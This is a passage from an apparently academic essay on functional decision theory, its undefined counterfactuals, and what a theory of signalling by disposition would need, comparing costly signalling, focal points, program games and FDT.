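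When Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, one of his main complaints was that they don't explain how to work out the probabilities under such a supposition. As far as he knows, "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions". In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one box, an agent who supposes that it recommends two can derive that the opaque box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. She could refuse to draw such conclusions, but she would then be certain of the basic facts of arithmetic while doubting some of what they entail, which breaks the rules of probability.

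He also asks how far the supposition should reach. In a case he calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. The same question arises with the blunt predictor, since the agent has to decide how many other people's choices would change with hers.

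Bentham's Bulldog argues that the problem affects every case in which the predictor isn't running an exact copy of the agent. If her algorithm had given a different answer, there seems to be no fact about whether a similar algorithm would also have done so. Using statistical correlation would fill this gap, but it would conflict with FDT in some cases. Suppose a predictor checks for a gene that nearly always accompanies two-boxing. An agent who learned that she was going to one-box would expect to lack the gene and find a full box. Correlation therefore favours one-boxing, but FDT is supposed to recommend taking both boxes, because her choice has no influence on her genes.

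It is also unclear when two physical processes run the same algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog quotes MacAskill's example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when a familiar one doesn't. The two calculators compute different things if the foreign one's minus sign has its usual meaning, but the same thing in different notation if it means the opposite. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that without answers to these questions, FDT is only "a collection of suggestions".

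Armstrong accepts that FDT is underdefined but thinks that an agent can get by without a general definition. In the case of the two calculators, the agent only needs to know that they match once she allows for the swapped signs. To look for matches with other predictors, she can compare code, try inputs that might make two processes diverge, or test a predictor's record in randomised trials. A match can also be partial, since two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike to an insultingly low offer and have nothing else in common. This is sensible advice for an agent who can run such tests, but a stranger's gut sense is harder to test, and Armstrong says that finding useful matches can be arbitrarily difficult.

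Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with a possible one, in which the agent supposes that she is the kind of person who one-boxes in this problem. This seems better suited to signalling, because a face-reading predictor judges what the person is like. But the supposition leaves open what else would be different about her. If she were a sincere one-boxer, she might also have a steadier voice, a different upbringing or a better reputation, and the predictor's forecast depends on which of these would change.

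People sympathetic to FDT also say the formal theory is missing. Nate Soares, who co-wrote FDT's founding paper, acknowledges in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) that nobody yet knows how to handle these dependencies in general, although many simple cases are clear. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers developed FDT.) A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* writes that many interesting problems need a "spirit of FDT", and that it is fair to complain that this is "not formalized well". *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* also concedes that an agent dealing with someone similar but not identical still needs the right counterfactuals.

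A commenter on the forum post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* describes FDT's "other unsolved problem" as the question of which agents are similar enough. Without an answer, even a theory that handled impossible suppositions perfectly would reliably cooperate only with exact copies of itself. The commenter also knows of no version of FDT that improves on UDT's reliance on a fixed search order.

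### What a full theory would have to supply

The shrewd human predictor raises four questions that a theory of signalling by disposition would have to answer:

- Which dispositions can the predictor read, and how accurately?
- What would the predictor infer from a disposition that the agent doesn't have?
- Where do the players stop reasoning about each other's expectations?
- If several conventions for reading dispositions would work, which one will the players use?

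The existing theories each answer some of them:

| | Readable dispositions | Inference from other dispositions | End of the regress | Choice of convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Costly signalling** | None directly; the receiver sees a signal of a fixed type | Assumed as part of the receiver's beliefs | Equilibrium | Only where costs differ |
| **Lewis's signalling games** | None; signals report facts such as the troops' route | Fixed by the receiver's policy | Precedent and salience | Precedent and salience, without a formal definition |
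| **Focal-point theories** | None | None | A level-0 player or team reasoning | Yes, if the theorist supplies the frame |
| **Program games** | The whole program, without error | Found by proof or simulation | Löb's theorem or a random stop | None |
| **Pragmatic FDT** | Whatever the agent can match and test | Derived from the match | A return to CDT if no match is useful | None |

The entry for costly signalling takes account of work after Spence, in which economists proposed rules about what a receiver may reasonably infer from an unexpected signal. These rules can eliminate some of the wasteful standards in Spence's model. But they work by comparing costs and benefits, so they give no basis for choosing between a steady voice and a steady gaze that are equally hard to fake.

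Focal-point theories can determine which mark an agent should display, given the right information. Suppose 60% of predictors notice a steady voice, 40% notice a steady gaze, and each predictor fills the box if it notices the mark the agent displays. The agent should then steady her voice. Variable frame theory takes these percentages as given. It would also have to take the meaning of the mark as given, since a predictor that notices a steady voice might interpret it as a sign of sincerity or of long practice at lying.

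Program games answer the first three questions exactly, but they depend heavily on accurate reading. Consider Oesterheld's program that cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulation of its opponent. Suppose each reading of a program, including those inside the simulations, fails independently with probability *m*, and a misread program appears to defect. Two such programs then cooperate with a probability *c* that satisfies

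*c* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *m*)*c*.

If ε and *m* are both 1%, *c* is only about 50%, because errors accumulate along the chain of simulations. Raising ε to 10% shortens the chain and raises *c* to 92%, but it also gives defectors ten times as many chances to exploit outright cooperation. A human predictor would presumably err far more than 1% of the time, though people also don't reason through long chains of simulations.

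No model in the literature covered here answers all four questions together, though nothing here shows that a full theory is impossible. Halpern and Pass's translucent players already allow for imperfect reading, and somebody could add that to program games and take the visible features from variable frame theory. The last question would remain, because players who read each other more accurately still wouldn't know which of two equally good marks to use.

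### Whether a new formalism is needed

Some people doubt that anything is missing. In a 2017 exchange with Soares that MIRI published, an anonymous reader who works in game theory thinks that problems with predictors are ambiguous, and that game theorists would get the right answer once someone specified the problems fully. On this view, FDT is a useful way to write down such problems, which standard methods can then solve.

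Soares replies that the disagreement is about what counts as a best response. His example is Death in Damascus. Death predicts which city a woman will be in tomorrow and waits for her there, and she can either stay in Damascus or pay to travel to Aleppo. The reader argues that the story breaks the usual assumptions of game theory, because whichever city the woman correctly expects to be in, she would do better in the other. Soares says this is true only if she holds Death's location fixed while she considers moving. If she treats Death's prediction as depending on her choice, her best response is to stay in Damascus and save the cost of the journey. He adds that if game theorists assumed common knowledge that everyone follows FDT, they would predict cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

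The reader's view works well for a predictor with a known rule. The sharp-and-blunt example needed only ordinary arithmetic once *s* and *b* were given, and a leader–follower model gives Soares's answer in Damascus. DiGiovanni similarly argues that players who can read each other's source code need no special decision theory to cooperate. *Comments on McClennen* helps to explain why other cases are harder. It attributes the difficulty to an agent's strategy being evidence about something her actions cannot affect, whether or not she is playing against a rational opponent. This is often true of a face-reading predictor's forecast.

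Neither position settles which mark means "one-boxer". If agents can use either of two marks, a fully specified game between them and predictors has an equilibrium for each mark, and standard theory identifies both. FDT doesn't select one either, unless the players already reason alike about voices and gazes. Full specification would help only if it included the players' expectations about the convention, but a theory of focal points is supposed to explain those expectations.

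*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no fact about which decision theory is correct, because the answer depends on how one makes the question precise. The lack of such a fact matters less for signalling, since the rival camps disagree mostly about acts and much less about dispositions.

Someone on Schelling's side could object that the choice of convention is an empirical matter. Schelling thought nobody could deduce what two people will both notice, and an agent who wants to signal may not need to. In the example of the two marks, she needs to know only whether more predictors check the voice or the gaze, which she could learn from a survey. The experiments with people and language models support him, since the cues that work differ between groups.

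This is a good reason not to expect a formula that produces conventions from rationality alone. But a survey can't replace a theory entirely, because its results may change once agents start to use them. If predictors learn that agents have adopted a mark to get full boxes, they may stop trusting it or put more effort into looking closely. A new kind of partner may have no record to survey. A formal theory could take the convention from observation and still work out how predictors and agents would respond to it. For the sharp and blunt predictors, somebody would have to measure *s*, *b* and how much *b* would fall if agents became less willing to one-box. The matching experiments measured none of these, because their players had no dispositions to read.
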